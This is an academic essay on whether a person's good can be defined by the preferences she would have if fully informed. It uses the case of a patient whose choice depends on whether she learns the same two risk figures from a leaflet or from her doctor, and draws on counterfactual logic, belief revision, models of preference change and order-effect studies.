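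A defender of the rule could reply that what is good for people often depends on trivial facts, such as whether a cloud overhead means Ana should carry an umbrella. But the cloud matters because it could get her wet. The position of an unopened leaflet affects only which imaginary Ana we consult, since her life on the tablet would go the same way whether the leaflet was on the table or in the bin.

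For some purposes the nearest world is the right one to consider. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, discuss the theory that an event harms someone to the extent that she would have been better off without it. In their example, Ruth plans to toss a coin at the next junction. If she turns right she will very probably find treasure, and if she turns left a gang will very probably capture and enslave her. She dies before reaching the junction. If the rest of her life would have been worth 5 in the first case and −5 in the second, the harm of her death is indeterminate between those values, since nothing favours one way of surviving over another. Pitcovski and Peet don't find this especially worrying, and it does seem a fair description of her prospects, since one road really did lead to treasure and the other to the gang.

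We want to know how Ana would judge the tablet without her ignorance, not what she missed by staying ignorant this morning. The nearest way to remove her ignorance need not be a good one, because it is chosen for how little it changes everything else, which has nothing to do with why we asked.

### Changing what came before

Lewis regarded backtracking as non-standard, but people sometimes do it. Ana's brother would be backtracking if he reasoned that she never reads leaflets and so must have phoned the doctor.

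In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado illustrate how much this can matter with an example adapted from Pearl. Anne, who commands a firing squad, blows her whistle. Bob and Chuck always shoot when she does, and they never miss. Both shoot, and Dan dies. Would Dan have survived if Bob had not shot? On Pearl's theory, we change only whether Bob shoots, so Chuck still shoots and Dan still dies. On Hiddleston's rival theory, we have to respect the causal laws. Bob always shoots when Anne blows her whistle, so if he had not shot, she would not have blown it. Then Chuck would not have shot either, and Dan would have lived.

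Earlier studies gave conflicting results about which way people reason. In one, about 80 per cent of participants answered as Pearl's theory predicts, while in another almost everyone backtracked. Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that participants in the first study answered about the final effect before the cause, whereas those in the second mostly started with the cause. They therefore recruited 320 people online and showed each a simple device wired like the firing squad, in which component A operates B and C, and these operate D. Everyone imagined that B was in a different state. Half then answered questions about A, then C, then D, and the other half answered them in reverse order.

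Of the 160 people who considered the cause first, 36 backtracked consistently and 42 answered as Pearl's theory predicts. Of the 160 who considered the effect first, 15 backtracked and 68 followed Pearl. The rest, about half of each group, fitted neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people work through a system bit by bit and don't consider how a change came about until a question prompts them to. Wording can have a similar effect. They report an experiment by Rips and Edwards in which people backtracked less when told to suppose a component had "failed" than when told it had "not operated", presumably because "failed" suggests a fault in that component alone.

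These devices were abstract, and how people answer doesn't settle how they ought to answer. But someone also has to question the relatives who decide for patients, and has to choose an order for the questions. If the results carry over, Ana's brother is more likely to think of the phone call and report that she would accept if the doctor first asks how she would have found out, and then what she would have wanted. If the doctor asked only the second question, her brother might never think of the phone call.

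### Why she would have found out

Suppose Ana doesn't know the figures because medical statistics frighten her and she has chosen not to open the leaflet. If she had read it, would she have done so despite her fear, or would she have been less afraid?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks the same question about choices in *Why would you do that?*, a blog post on decision theory. Suppose you have every reason to choose one option. If you had chosen the other, either your brain would have misfired or you would have had different beliefs and desires, and both answers cause problems. Someone who is afraid of heights sensibly stays away from a cliff edge. If going there would have meant not being afraid, he might have had a lovely time, and decision theory would wrongly imply that he should have gone. If it would have meant a misfire, he would have turned straight round, puzzled, and looked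 for a doctor, which isn't what we want to know about when we ask how good it would be to go to the edge.

If we suppose Ana opens the leaflet because she is braver, she might not mind the side effect, but only because we gave her the courage. If we suppose instead that her hand opens it by accident, she is as frightened as ever and now has a number to fear. Giving each case some chance combines the problems of both, as Schwarz observes about choices.

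A commenter on the post suggests a solution, using a puzzle learned from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suppose Bob pays no attention to clothes. It seems true that he wouldn't have noticed if the commenter had worn a pink shirt today. Yet if a small miracle had turned the shirt pink in front of him, he would have noticed. We naturally imagine the commenter putting on a pink shirt that morning, because we assume shirts don't change colour. The commenter proposes holding such assumptions fixed and looking for the closest world that satisfies them. For Ana, we could hold fixed that figures don't appear in people's heads from nowhere and that her values stay as they are.

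This at least rules out some silly routes. The commenter concedes that the framework lacks an account of where the fixed assumptions come from, and Schwarz replies that the original dilemma remains. If we hold Ana's fear fixed, we still need to explain why she opened the leaflet, and if we don't, we are asking what a braver woman would prefer. We could have someone else read it aloud to her, but that would change the route by which she learns more.

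### One antecedent or several

Perhaps the antecedent should cover all the routes at once, as in "if Ana had learned B and R from the leaflet, the doctor or her friend". Philosophers and linguists have argued for fifty years about conditionals with "or" in the antecedent. If we hear that a match would have been cancelled if it had rained or snowed, we conclude that rain would have stopped it and that snow would have too. This inference, from "if A or B, C" to both "if A, C" and "if B, C", is called simplification of disjunctive antecedents. If it is valid, the position of the leaflet no longer matters. Neither "she would decline" nor "she would accept" is true of Ana's routes taken together, because she wouldn't decline after seeing the doctor and wouldn't accept after reading the leaflet.

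Closeness theories don't make simplification valid. On a hot day, worlds with rain are plausibly closer than worlds with snow, in which case only the rain worlds count. McKay and van Inwagen also gave a well-known apparent counterexample. It sounds right that if Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis in the Second World War, it would have joined the Axis, but it doesn't seem to follow that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. According to Schwarz, defenders of simplification reply that the first sentence is appropriate only if there was no way Spain would have joined the Allies, and that in this case the strange conclusion is true.

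Schwarz shows in *Unspecific antecedents* that simplification also clashes with conditional excluded middle, which implies that Ana either would or would not decline if she knew more. Here is the argument applied to her routes.

1. If she learned from the leaflet, she would decline.
2. So it is false that if she learned from the leaflet, she would not decline.
3. So it is false that if she learned from the leaflet or the doctor, she would not decline. Otherwise, by simplification, she would not decline after the leaflet.
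4. So, by conditional excluded middle, if she learned from the leaflet or the doctor, she would decline.
5. So, by simplification, if she learned from the doctor, she would decline.

But she would accept. Anyone who keeps conditional excluded middle, as Stalnaker does, has to give up simplification as a rule of logic.

Schwarz explains the appeal of simplification as an implicature, something listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words although the sentence doesn't entail it. If the speaker knew that rain would have stopped the match and snow would not, she could have left out the snow. She mentioned both, so we conclude that either would have stopped it. The effect reverses under negation, as such inferences often do. "I don't think they would have called off the match if it had rained or snowed" conveys that the match would have gone ahead in either kind of weather. If simplification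 were an entailment, the denial would be justified as long as the match would have gone ahead in one of them.

On this account, it matters that "if Ana knew B and R" contains no "or". Schwarz points out that "if Spain had joined the war, Hitler would have been pleased" sounds fine, but becomes doubtful once we add "on the side of the Allies or the Axis", because naming the possibilities prompts us to check each of them. Likewise, Ana's doctor could say that Ana would accept if she knew the figures, and this would sound fine until somebody mentioned the leaflet. A theorist of well-being could therefore say that we created the difficulty by listing routes, and that the plain conditional was true all along. But it is true only if one of the conversations is closer than the leaflet, which still depends on what is lying on the table.

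Experimental evidence suggests that people check every possibility when a sentence lists them. In *Simplification of disjunctive antecedents*, Zani, Ciardelli and Sanfelici (2026) showed 148 children aged four to nine and 28 adults a set of races between animals, each with its own prize. In one, the hare won, the squirrel was close behind and the tortoise had barely left the start. A panda who sometimes lies then said that if the squirrel or the tortoise had won, it would have got a hazelnut, which was the squirrel's prize. On a closeness theory, anyone who thinks the squirrel was the likelier alternative winner should judge this true, but almost nobody answered that way. Adults nearly always rejected such sentences, whichever prize the panda named. Even in races where they agreed that the squirrel would have won if the hare had not, their answers fitted simplification 88 per cent of the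 time.

The children varied more, and 45 per cent of their response patterns fit simplification. Ten refused throughout to call the sentences true or false, and children who refused often explained that the sentences were "half true and half false". Zani and colleagues think this may support theories on which such a conditional is true if every listed possibility leads to the consequent, false if none does, and otherwise neither. "Half true and half false" also fits the claim that Ana would decline if she learned the figures from the leaflet or the doctor.

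### One treatment with several versions

Statisticians who study medical treatments face a similar problem. They write Y(a) for the outcome a person would have if she received treatment a, which assumes that there is only one such outcome. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, consider an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. If a patient would survive with the first surgeon and die with the third, her outcome under surgery is undefined until we say who operates. They therefore write Y(a, k) for the outcome of treatment a given by means k. If we treat knowing B and R as treatment 1, we get

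Y(1, leaflet) = decline,

Y(1, doctor) = accept,

Y(1, friend) = accept.

We may drop k only if every version leads to the same outcome, and whether it does depends on which outcome we mean. All three routes give the same answer about whether Ana could recite the two figures. VanderWeele (2018), in *eAppendix for "On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework"*, counts a hypothetical intervention as well defined for a given outcome if each person has a unique value of that outcome, or a unique distribution of values. By this standard, giving Ana the figures is well defined for what she can recite, but not for what she decides. Telling Fred where the diamond is counts as well defined even for his decision.

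Versions can themselves have versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers stop within three months, some supplement with other food, and some use a bottle. "The doctor told her" likewise covers both a cheerful doctor and a tired one. We need to describe a route only in enough detail that the remaining differences would not affect what Ana would decide.

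VanderWeele and Hernan can often proceed without naming a surgeon. They define K(a) as the version a person would have received if she had received treatment a, and set

Y(a) = Y(a, K(a)).

They can then average over patients. This makes sense in a hospital, because a patient who can't choose her surgeon wants to know how the operation tends to turn out with the surgeons who actually perform it, and a health service can't have its best surgeon do every operation. In Ana's case, K(1) is the route by which she would have learned the figures, so we are back to the kitchen table example. The hospital patient also has a reason to care which surgeon she would get, since that surgeon will operate on her. Ana has no such reason to care about the route, because the leaflet is imaginary and nobody will read it to her.

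### Being informed without becoming informed

Could we leave out the learning and ask what Ana would prefer if she simply had the information? We would keep her values as they are, add the figures and work out her preference, much as we changed one probability for the university applicant and recalculated.

Holding a person's values fixed while adding information is easy if those values are recorded somewhere apart from her reactions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot with an instruction to maximize paperclips written into a slot in its design. We could give Clippy any amount of knowledge and check that the slot still contained the same instruction. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, though he grants that this may be disputed. On his picture, our beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed together, and idealization was meant to get a definite set of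 values out of the mixture. We can't hold those values fixed while we add information, because they are what we were trying to find.

Carlsmith also objects to jumping directly to whichever informed person is most similar to the original. He compares this to asking whether he would be rotten if he were an egg. We might pick out the most Carlsmith-like egg, but it is hard to see why its condition should tell us anything about him. An Ana who knows two more figures is far more like Ana than any egg is like Carlsmith. Still, two candidates at noon share Ana's past up to this morning and know both B and R, and only one of them wants the tablet. We can't choose between them by asking whose preference is more like Ana's, because she has no settled preference to compare with theirs.

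We also can't easily describe an Ana who knows the figures without having learned them by any route. If she remembers the figures but not where they came from, she has good reason not to trust them. If we also have her remember a source, we have to decide whether she remembers a leaflet or a doctor.

### More than anyone could know

Anyone can take in two figures, but Harsanyi's test calls for all the relevant facts, and for a choice that shapes a whole life these might be more than any human could remember or understand. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, for reasons it can't explain to him. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

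Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* defends the standard view that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, because there is no possible world where the antecedent holds and the consequent fails. If Ana couldn't possibly know everything relevant, this view makes it true that she would prefer the tablet if she did, and also true that she would prefer to go without it. A theory that identifies her good with what she would prefer under those conditions would then make each option better for her than the other.

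Opponents of the standard view think that some of these conditionals are false. One example goes back to Daniel Nolan. Squaring the circle is impossible, yet it seems false that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had secretly done it, and true that they would not have cared. Some philosophers therefore add impossible worlds to the possible ones. Williamson disagrees and attributes our reactions to a usually reliable rule of thumb that sometimes misleads us. Even if his opponents are right, this gives a theorist of well-being little help, because she would have to say which impossible Ana was closest to the actual one.

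She would do better to deny that the antecedent is impossible. As Williamson explains, the problem arises only if the antecedent could not have been true in the widest objective sense, which counts even very remote possibilities. No human brain can hold all the relevant facts, but perhaps a person could have had a much larger brain. In that case the conditional isn't automatically true, and we again have to choose among worlds, this time very distant ones. But perhaps nothing with such a mind could be Ana, just as, on Williamson's view, whales could not have been fish. Carlsmith suggests that the informed being might not need to be the same person, so long as it is psychologically continuous with the original. That avoids the impossibility, but then we are no longer asking what Ana would prefer.

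A less demanding test avoids the problem. Fumagalli requires only some degree of accurate information and considered judgement, which an ordinary person can have. Ana could have both after two minutes with the leaflet or after twenty minutes on the phone.

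## When the order and manner of learning change the result

The leaflet gives Ana B and then R, while her doctor explains R and then B. She ends up with the same two figures either way. For one kind of person, the order provably makes no difference, and the proof helps us see how Ana must differ from that person.

### When order makes no difference

Suppose Ana has a probability for every proposition that bears on her choice, and that she updates by conditionalization. That is, when she learns something for certain, her new probability for any proposition X is her old probability for X given what she has learned. Let B and R now stand for the propositions that state the two figures, and let P be her probabilities before she learns either. If she learns B and then R, her probability for X becomes

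P(X and R | B) / P(R | B) = P(X and B and R) / P(B and R) = P(X | B and R).

If she learns R and then B, it becomes

If a person updates by conditionalization, learning R and then B gives X the same probability as learning both at once: P(X and B | R) / P(B | R) = P(X and B and R) / P(B and R) = P(X | B and R). Learning B first gives the same result.

Ana's probabilities therefore end up the same in either order. If her utilities have not changed, her expected utilities and the preferences derived from them are the same too. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this point directly about preferences in 1977. In his model, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the value of X to someone who has just learned A is the value that "X and A" had for her beforehand. Once Ana has learned both figures, she values taking the tablet as much as she previously valued taking it with B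 and R both true.

The argument assumes that she gets the same total evidence by both routes, that she forgets nothing, that she learns nothing about the tablet from the route itself, and that her utilities stay fixed. Any of these assumptions can fail.

Forgetting is the least interesting case. By the time Ana reads about the risk on the back of the leaflet, she may have forgotten that the benefit on the front was for ten years of treatment rather than one. She can still recite both figures, so she counts as knowing B and R, but she is reasoning without a detail she read. We can fix this by letting her reread the front.

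It is harder to stop the route from being informative. Let E be the proposition that the tablet does Ana more good than harm. Suppose she thinks that her doctor, who knows her medical history, likes to give the bad news before recommending something. She thinks that, whatever the figures are, there is an 80 per cent chance that the doctor starts with the risk if E is true, and a 40 per cent chance if E is false. Hearing the risk first then doubles the odds of E. If the figures alone would leave her at a probability of 0.4, which is odds of 2 to 3, she ends up with odds of 4 to 3, or a probability of about 0.57. If she accepts the tablet whenever P(E) is above 0.5, she would accept because of the order of the doctor's sentences, and she would be right to. She has still updated by conditionalization, but she has learned B, R and the fact that her doctor started with the risk, and the leaflet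 could not have taught her that last fact.

### Evidence that falls short of certainty

People often change their minds without becoming certain of anything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone goes off the idea of a holiday in Florida merely because a hurricane next week now seems more likely. Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Suppose an experience moves Ana's probability for E to a new value q. Her new probability for any other proposition X is then

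Q(X) = P(X | E) × q + P(X | not E) × (1 − q).

She keeps her opinions about what is likely if E is true and what is likely if E is false, and changes only how much weight each gets. Let X be the claim that in a year she would be glad to have taken the tablet. She gives X a probability of 0.9 if E is true and 0.2 if E is false. If reading about the benefit moves P(E) to 0.7, her probability for X becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. If her new probability for E is 1, the rule gives the same result as conditionalizing on E.

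Now suppose Ana starts with P(E) at 0.5, a passage about the benefit sets it to 0.7, and a passage about the risk sets it to 0.4. Her final probability depends only on which passage she reads last, however impressive the other one was. She ends at 0.4 and declines if she reads about the risk last, but ends at 0.7 and accepts if she reads about the benefit last.

This looks like a mistake on Ana's part, as though she had thrown away half of what she read. Hartry Field in 1978 and Carl Wagner in 2002 argued, in effect, that the mistake is in how we described the evidence. The figure of 0.7 reflects what Ana thought before she read the passage as well as the passage itself. To isolate what the passage contributes, we should record the factor by which it multiplies the odds of E. Moving from even odds to a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3, takes a factor of 7/3. Moving from even odds to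 0.4 takes a factor of 2/3. If Ana applies both factors, her odds become

1 × 7/3 × 2/3 = 14/9,

which is a probability of 14/23, or about 0.61. Multiplication gives the same answer in either order, so she accepts whichever passage she reads first.

In these terms, the evidence in the two original sequences differed in more than its order. When Ana read about the risk second, she went from 0.7 to 0.4, which means her odds were multiplied by 2/7. Reading about it first would have multiplied them by 2/3. The passage about the risk therefore had a much stronger effect on her after she had read about the benefit.

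Daniel Garber pointed out a difficulty for Field's version in 1980. If the factor belongs to the experience, then repeating the experience should multiply the odds by that factor again. Ana could read the passage about the benefit three times and reach odds of 343 to 27, a probability of about 0.93, without learning anything new after the first reading. We could sensibly give a second reading a factor of 1, but then the factor depends on what Ana has already read as well as on the passage. This matters less here because the passages cover different things.

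Some inputs should replace what came before. If a specialist who has read everything Ana has read tells her that the probability is 0.4, she might sensibly adopt that figure instead of multiplying it into her own. This is justified because the specialist has already taken the earlier evidence into account, not because the specialist spoke last.

Harsanyi and Arneson both require a person to reason without error, so their tests can handle this kind of route dependence. If Ana decides by the last passage she read, although it gives her no reason to discount the other one, she is reasoning badly, and neither test has to count her preference. Both tests would count the preference she would have if she combined the passages properly, and she would then accept in either order.

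### Giving up beliefs one at a time

Ana may hold beliefs without assigning them probabilities. Belief revision theory studies how such beliefs should change. Its standard version dates from 1985 and is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. One of its rules is Preservation. If new information is compatible with everything you believe, you keep all your beliefs and add the new information.

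Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* adapts a problem case that Stalnaker published in 1994, involving the same composers Lewis used to illustrate ties. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She then learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. She stops believing that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet is French, since either belief could be wrong, but still believes that Satie is French. Next she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, which is compatible with her current beliefs because all three could be French. Preservation requires her to keep believing that Satie is French, so she must conclude that Verdi and Bizet are French as well.

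If someone had told her both things at once, she would have learned that all three are compatriots, and she might reasonably have wondered whether they were all French or all Italian. If she did, but followed Preservation when the messages came separately, her beliefs would depend on whether she got the news in one message or two. So would the preferences she derived from them, such as whether to bet that Satie is French. The order of the two messages would not matter, because if she had heard about Satie first, she would have kept her belief that Bizet is French and again concluded that all three are.

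There are two ways to remove the mismatch. Lin describes someone who gives up her belief about Satie after the second message, which violates Preservation but doesn't seem irrational. The full AGM theory instead requires that a combined message lead her to believe everything the separate messages would, provided the second is compatible with what she believes after the first. She would then conclude that all three are French when she hears everything at once. Stalnaker's original case was an objection to a requirement of this kind. Under either solution, it no longer matters whether the messages arrive together or separately, but the solutions differ on what she should believe.

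The AGM theory of belief revision doesn't determine what to believe when a later message contradicts an earlier one. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, gives the example of Sophia, who believes that it will rain on Tuesday and be sunny on Wednesday, and that weather forecasts are always reliable. AGM ranks her beliefs by how firmly she holds them. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days and, following the ranking, gives up her belief in a sunny Wednesday and keeps her trust in forecasts. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts aren't always reliable, and to choose between these she needs a new ranking that includes what she heard on Monday. AGM uses her old ranking to revise her beliefs but doesn't supply a new one. Later theorists have proposed rules for updating the ranking as well, and Huber notes that different rules return different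 results. According to Jin and Thielscher, in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, the best-known additional rules allow someone to cancel everything she has newly learned as soon as she learns a fact that contradicts some of her beliefs.

*When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn 2013) discusses at length another of Stalnaker's examples, which shows how odd this can be. Two fair coins lie in two closed boxes. Alice reports that the first coin is heads, and Bert reports that the second is heads. Two more reliable witnesses then contradict them. Carla reports that the first coin is tails, and Dora reports that the second is tails. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports that the first coin is heads. It seems obvious that we should now believe Elmer about the first coin and Dora about the second. But under one proposed rule, learning one thing and then something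 incompatible with it should have the same result as learning only the later thing. Carla's and Dora's reports, taken together, are incompatible with Elmer's, so we have to discard both and go back to believing that the second coin is heads, although Elmer never mentioned that coin.

Pacuit and colleagues build a probabilistic model in which we have probabilities for the reports as well as for the coins, and we conditionalize on who reported what. Suppose, to put illustrative numbers on it, that the witnesses make independent errors, that Alice and Bert are right 80 per cent of the time, Carla and Dora 95 per cent, and Elmer 99 per cent. The odds that the first coin is heads are then

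(80/20) × (5/95) × (99/1) ≈ 20.8,

a probability of about 0.95. For the second coin they are (80/20) × (5/95) ≈ 0.21, so the probability of tails is about 0.83. These are the beliefs we wanted, and the witnesses could have spoken in any order. If Carla and Dora had worked together, however, Elmer's correction of Carla might also be a reason to doubt Dora. Stalnaker (2008), in *Iterated Belief Revision*, concludes that little of substance can be said about repeated revision unless we explicitly represent information about our sources.

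The same goes for Ana if her doctor tells her that one statement in the leaflet is wrong. Whether she should still trust the rest depends on why that statement was wrong. A misprint gives her little reason to doubt the other statements, but if the leaflet is ten years out of date, they may be wrong too. Her brother can't use the two figures alone to work out what she would believe. He also needs to know what she thinks of the leaflet and the doctor.

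### When learning changes what she cares about

So far Ana's utilities have stayed fixed. But information can change a fundamental preference without giving the person a reason to change it. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone she loves and then no longer cares for parties. The news changes her preference by hurting her, not by showing that parties are a poor means to something else she wants.

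Let w be the weight that Ana gives to avoiding the illness, with the remaining 1 − w going to avoiding the side effect. Suppose that the two figures are such that she accepts if w is above 0.5 and declines if it is below. She starts at exactly 0.5. Reading about the benefit makes the illness vivid to her and moves w halfway to 1. Reading about the risk makes the side effect vivid and moves w halfway to 0. If she reads about the benefit first, as in the leaflet, w goes

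0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375,

and she declines. If she hears about the risk first, as in the consultation, it goes

0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625,

and she accepts. In both cases she has the same beliefs about the tablet, has forgotten nothing and has made no mistake in reasoning.

This toy model illustrates only that a simple and fairly natural rule can produce Ana's pattern of choices without any difference in belief. Nobody has shown that people's values move halfway towards anything. If each experience had instead added or subtracted a fixed 0.2, Ana would have come back to 0.5 in either order.

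The model also gives some idea of when order should matter. If each experience moves w a fraction a of the way instead of half, and Ana starts at 0.5, she ends at 0.5 × (1 − a²) in one order and 0.5 × (1 + a²) in the other. The gap is a², which is 0.25 when a is one half but only 0.01 when a is one tenth. Someone who started at 0.6 and had these milder experiences would end at 0.576 or 0.586 and accept either way. So in this model, mild experiences can change the choice only of someone who was nearly undecided, while powerful ones can change the choices of many more people.

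### How three formal models treat the routes

Philosophers have built more serious models of preference change, and Strohmaier and Messerli compare several. In Franz Dietrich and Christian List's model, a person's preferences depend on which properties of her options motivate her at the time. She has a fixed weighing relation, which ranks every set of properties that could motivate her. Between two options, she prefers the one whose set of currently motivating properties ranks higher.

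Taking the tablet has the properties of protecting Ana and of possibly harming her, and not taking it has neither. Suppose her weighing relation is

{protects} > { } > {protects, could harm} > {could harm},

where { } is the set with no properties. If the leaflet leaves her motivated by both properties, the tablet ranks below doing nothing and she declines. If she comes away from the consultation motivated only by the protection, the tablet ranks above doing nothing and she accepts. She still knows R after the consultation, but R doesn't move her.

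Dietrich and List's model permits route dependence whenever different routes leave a person motivated by different properties. The model also limits route dependence. With this weighing relation, Ana could never prefer a tablet that could only harm her to doing nothing, whatever anyone told her and in whatever order. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that people's weighing relations are fixed, since no principle of rationality requires it and a psychological law requiring it would be surprising. They also argue that the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference, so the changes the model describes are not fundamental. If they are right about this, a theorist who insists on Ana's actual fundamental values can't use the model to discount either route, because those values are the same on both.

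Richard Bradley's account extends Jeffrey's rule from beliefs to desires. It starts from a change in how probable or desirable someone finds certain possibilities, and works out what her other attitudes must then be. If the possibilities are α₁, α₂ and so on, the new desirability of an option β is

W(β) = Σ [V(β | αᵢ) + W(αᵢ)] × Q(αᵢ | β),

where V is her old desirability function, W is the new one and Q gives her new probabilities. The expression in square brackets is the new desirability of β and αᵢ together. So the equation averages over the ways in which β could come true, according to how likely each is.

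Suppose Ana gives herself a 10 per cent chance of the side effect if she takes the tablet. On a scale where not taking it counts as 0, taking it without the side effect is worth 2 to her and taking it with the side effect is worth −10. The tablet is then worth

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8,

and she accepts. A photograph in the leaflet makes the side effect seem so dreadful that taking the tablet and getting it is now worth −30. The tablet is then worth 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, and she declines. If her doctor later talks her back to −10, she accepts again, but if the photograph comes after the talk, she ends up declining. As with Jeffrey's original rule, an input that sets a value replaces whatever an earlier input set. Field's remedy for beliefs was to record what each piece of evidence contributes independently of the starting point. We could describe changes of desire in the same way, as amounts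 to add or factors to multiply by, but it is less clear why we should. Two pieces of evidence about E can each bear on whether E is true. A photograph and a reassuring voice need not be evidence for anything, so there may be no correct way of combining them.

Bradley also represents a person with no settled view as a group of avatars with different desirabilities. She prefers one option to another only if all her avatars do. Ana might have a bold avatar who would take the tablet and a cautious one who would not, and she loses one of them as she makes up her mind. The leaflet could remove the bold avatar and the consultation the cautious one, which fits the earlier description of a gap in her preferences that could be resolved in more than one way. Bradley's account describes the result of losing an avatar, but not which experiences remove which avatars.

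Strohmaier and Messerli model whether a preference changes at all. In their example, Doyle and Paris are medical students who prefer medicine to physics. Both are distressed by a patient's death, and neither learns anything relevant from it. Doyle switches to physics and Paris doesn't. Strohmaier and Messerli explain this by saying that people are more or less committed to their preferences. Commitment is how hard a preference is to dislodge, not how strongly the person wants the thing. In the model, each experience pushes a person toward some preference with a certain intensity. She changes her mind if and only if that intensity is at least as great as her total commitment to the preferences she would have to give up, and she changes in whichever way gives up the least. If the patient's death has an intensity of 7, it overcomes Doyle's commitment of 6 but not Paris's commitment of 8.

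Suppose that in this model Ana starts out indifferent about the tablet, with a commitment of 3 to her indifference. Learning B suggests taking the tablet, with an intensity of 5, and learning R suggests not taking it, with an intensity of 4. Whichever figure she learns first overcomes her indifference and gives her a new preference. Whether the other figure then reverses that preference depends on how committed she is to it, and the model has no rule for setting that commitment.

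| Commitment to the new preference | Leaflet (B, then R) | Consultation (R, then B) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | declines | accepts |
| 4.5 | accepts | accepts |
| 6 | accepts | declines |

If new preferences are weakly held, the last figure determines Ana's choices, as in her story. If they are firmly held, the first figure does, and her choices are reversed. In between, the more intense experience determines them and the order doesn't matter. So the model allows route dependence but doesn't predict whether it occurs, or in which direction, unless we know how firmly people hold new preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli acknowledge that what determines commitments is an open question, and that measuring an experience's intensity separately from its effect on preferences would be a considerable challenge.

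### If only beliefs ever change

Some economists would say that all three models explain something that doesn't happen. In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that people's fundamental preferences never change and are the same for everyone. In their view, when people seem to acquire new tastes, their information or circumstances have changed instead. People who gave up shoulder pads after the 1980s had wanted social distinction all along, and shoulder pads no longer provided it. Heroin addicts want euphoria, and the more of it they have had, the more heroin they need to produce it.

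If this is right, the toy model is wrong about Ana. Assuming she reasons properly and her circumstances are otherwise the same, she can respond differently to the leaflet and the consultation only if they leave her with different beliefs. Perhaps she takes the doctor's twenty minutes as a sign that the tablet is worth having, or learns from the photograph that the side effect is worse than she had imagined. We could then list what she learned about the tablet from each and add the missing items to the antecedent. The leaflet could include the doctor's opinion, and the doctor could show her the photograph. She would then have the same preferences either way, because her relevant beliefs would be the same.

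A theorist of well-being might welcome this, but the phrase "a person's own preferences", which Harsanyi wanted to rely on, would no longer mean very much. If everyone has the same fundamental preferences, then once informed, Ana would prefer whatever anybody would prefer in her circumstances with her information. Her brother could work it out without knowing anything about her character or values. The theorist could drop Stigler and Becker's claim that everyone has the same fundamental preferences and hold only that each person's stay fixed. The routes would still lead Ana to the same preferences once they led her to the same beliefs.

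Strohmaier and Messerli reply that finding a model with stable preferences that fits what people do doesn't show that the model is true. If preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if heroin, which interferes with how the brain works, left all the fundamental ones unchanged. Growing up and pregnancy plausibly affect them too. Bradley objects that the beliefs we would have to attribute to people to keep their tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Dietrich and List add that if someone's preferences changed only in response to information, that person would need beliefs and preferences about a vastly larger range of possibilities, which makes the theory less plausible as psychology.

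These replies show that fundamental preferences probably do change sometimes, but not that Ana's would change this morning. To find out, we could look at how she expects to respond to what she learns. A person who updates by conditionalization can't foresee whether new evidence will raise or lower her probability for E, because her present probability is already the average of the probabilities she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If Ana were certain that any consultation would leave her at 0.7 and that any leaflet would leave her at 0.3, she would have to be at both 0.7 and 0.3 now, which is impossible. So if Ana knows herself well enough to predict that doctors always talk her into things and leaflets always put her off, learning facts about tablets can't be the whole explanation.

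## Evidence that the same facts can lead to different choices

Ana's story, in which she declines after the leaflet and accepts after the consultation, is invented, but psychologists have tested similar situations with real people. They randomly divide people into groups, present the same facts to each group in a different way, and compare what the groups choose.

### Risks first or benefits first

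Bergus, Levin and Elstein (2002), in *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, recruited 685 people aged 18 to 70 in the waiting rooms of primary care doctors. Each person read one of six brochures about treating disease of the carotid arteries, which supply blood to the brain. The treatments were aspirin, with low risk and low benefit, an operation with high risk and high benefit, and another operation with high risk and unknown benefit. Each of the three had one brochure that gave the benefits first and one that gave the risks first. The readers rated the treatment from 0 to 100 and reported whether they would consent to it.

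For aspirin, ratings fell by an average of 10.9 points among people who read about the risks second, but by only 5.2 points among those who read about them first. People who read about the risks second were also less likely to consent, with an odds ratio of 2.27. If 80 per cent of those who read the risks first consented (odds of 4 to 1), for example, about 64 per cent of the other group would have consented (odds of about 1.76 to 1). Ana's story follows the same direction, since her leaflet puts the risk second and she declines.

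Bergus and colleagues found no effect of order for either operation. This contrast with aspirin is less certain than the aspirin result itself, because each treatment had only about 230 readers, and finding a significant order effect for one treatment but not another does not establish that the effects differ. The readers were also responding to a brochure, and their answers did not determine whether they would have surgery.

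A second experiment is even closer to Ana's case. In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer information about tamoxifen, a drug that can help prevent a first breast cancer but has risks. Women who learned about the risks first thought more favourably of the drug than women who learned about the benefits first. But the order made no difference among women who also received information about competing risks to their health.

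This suggests a hopeful explanation for Ana's case. She may have two figures and no idea whether either is large, so she relies on whichever she heard last. If she also knew how the illness compared with the other risks she faces, the leaflet and the consultation might lead her to the same decision. The tamoxifen result supports this only for one drug and one kind of extra information, and it concerns what women thought of the drug rather than whether they took it. Still, it shows that an order effect can be a sign that people need more information.

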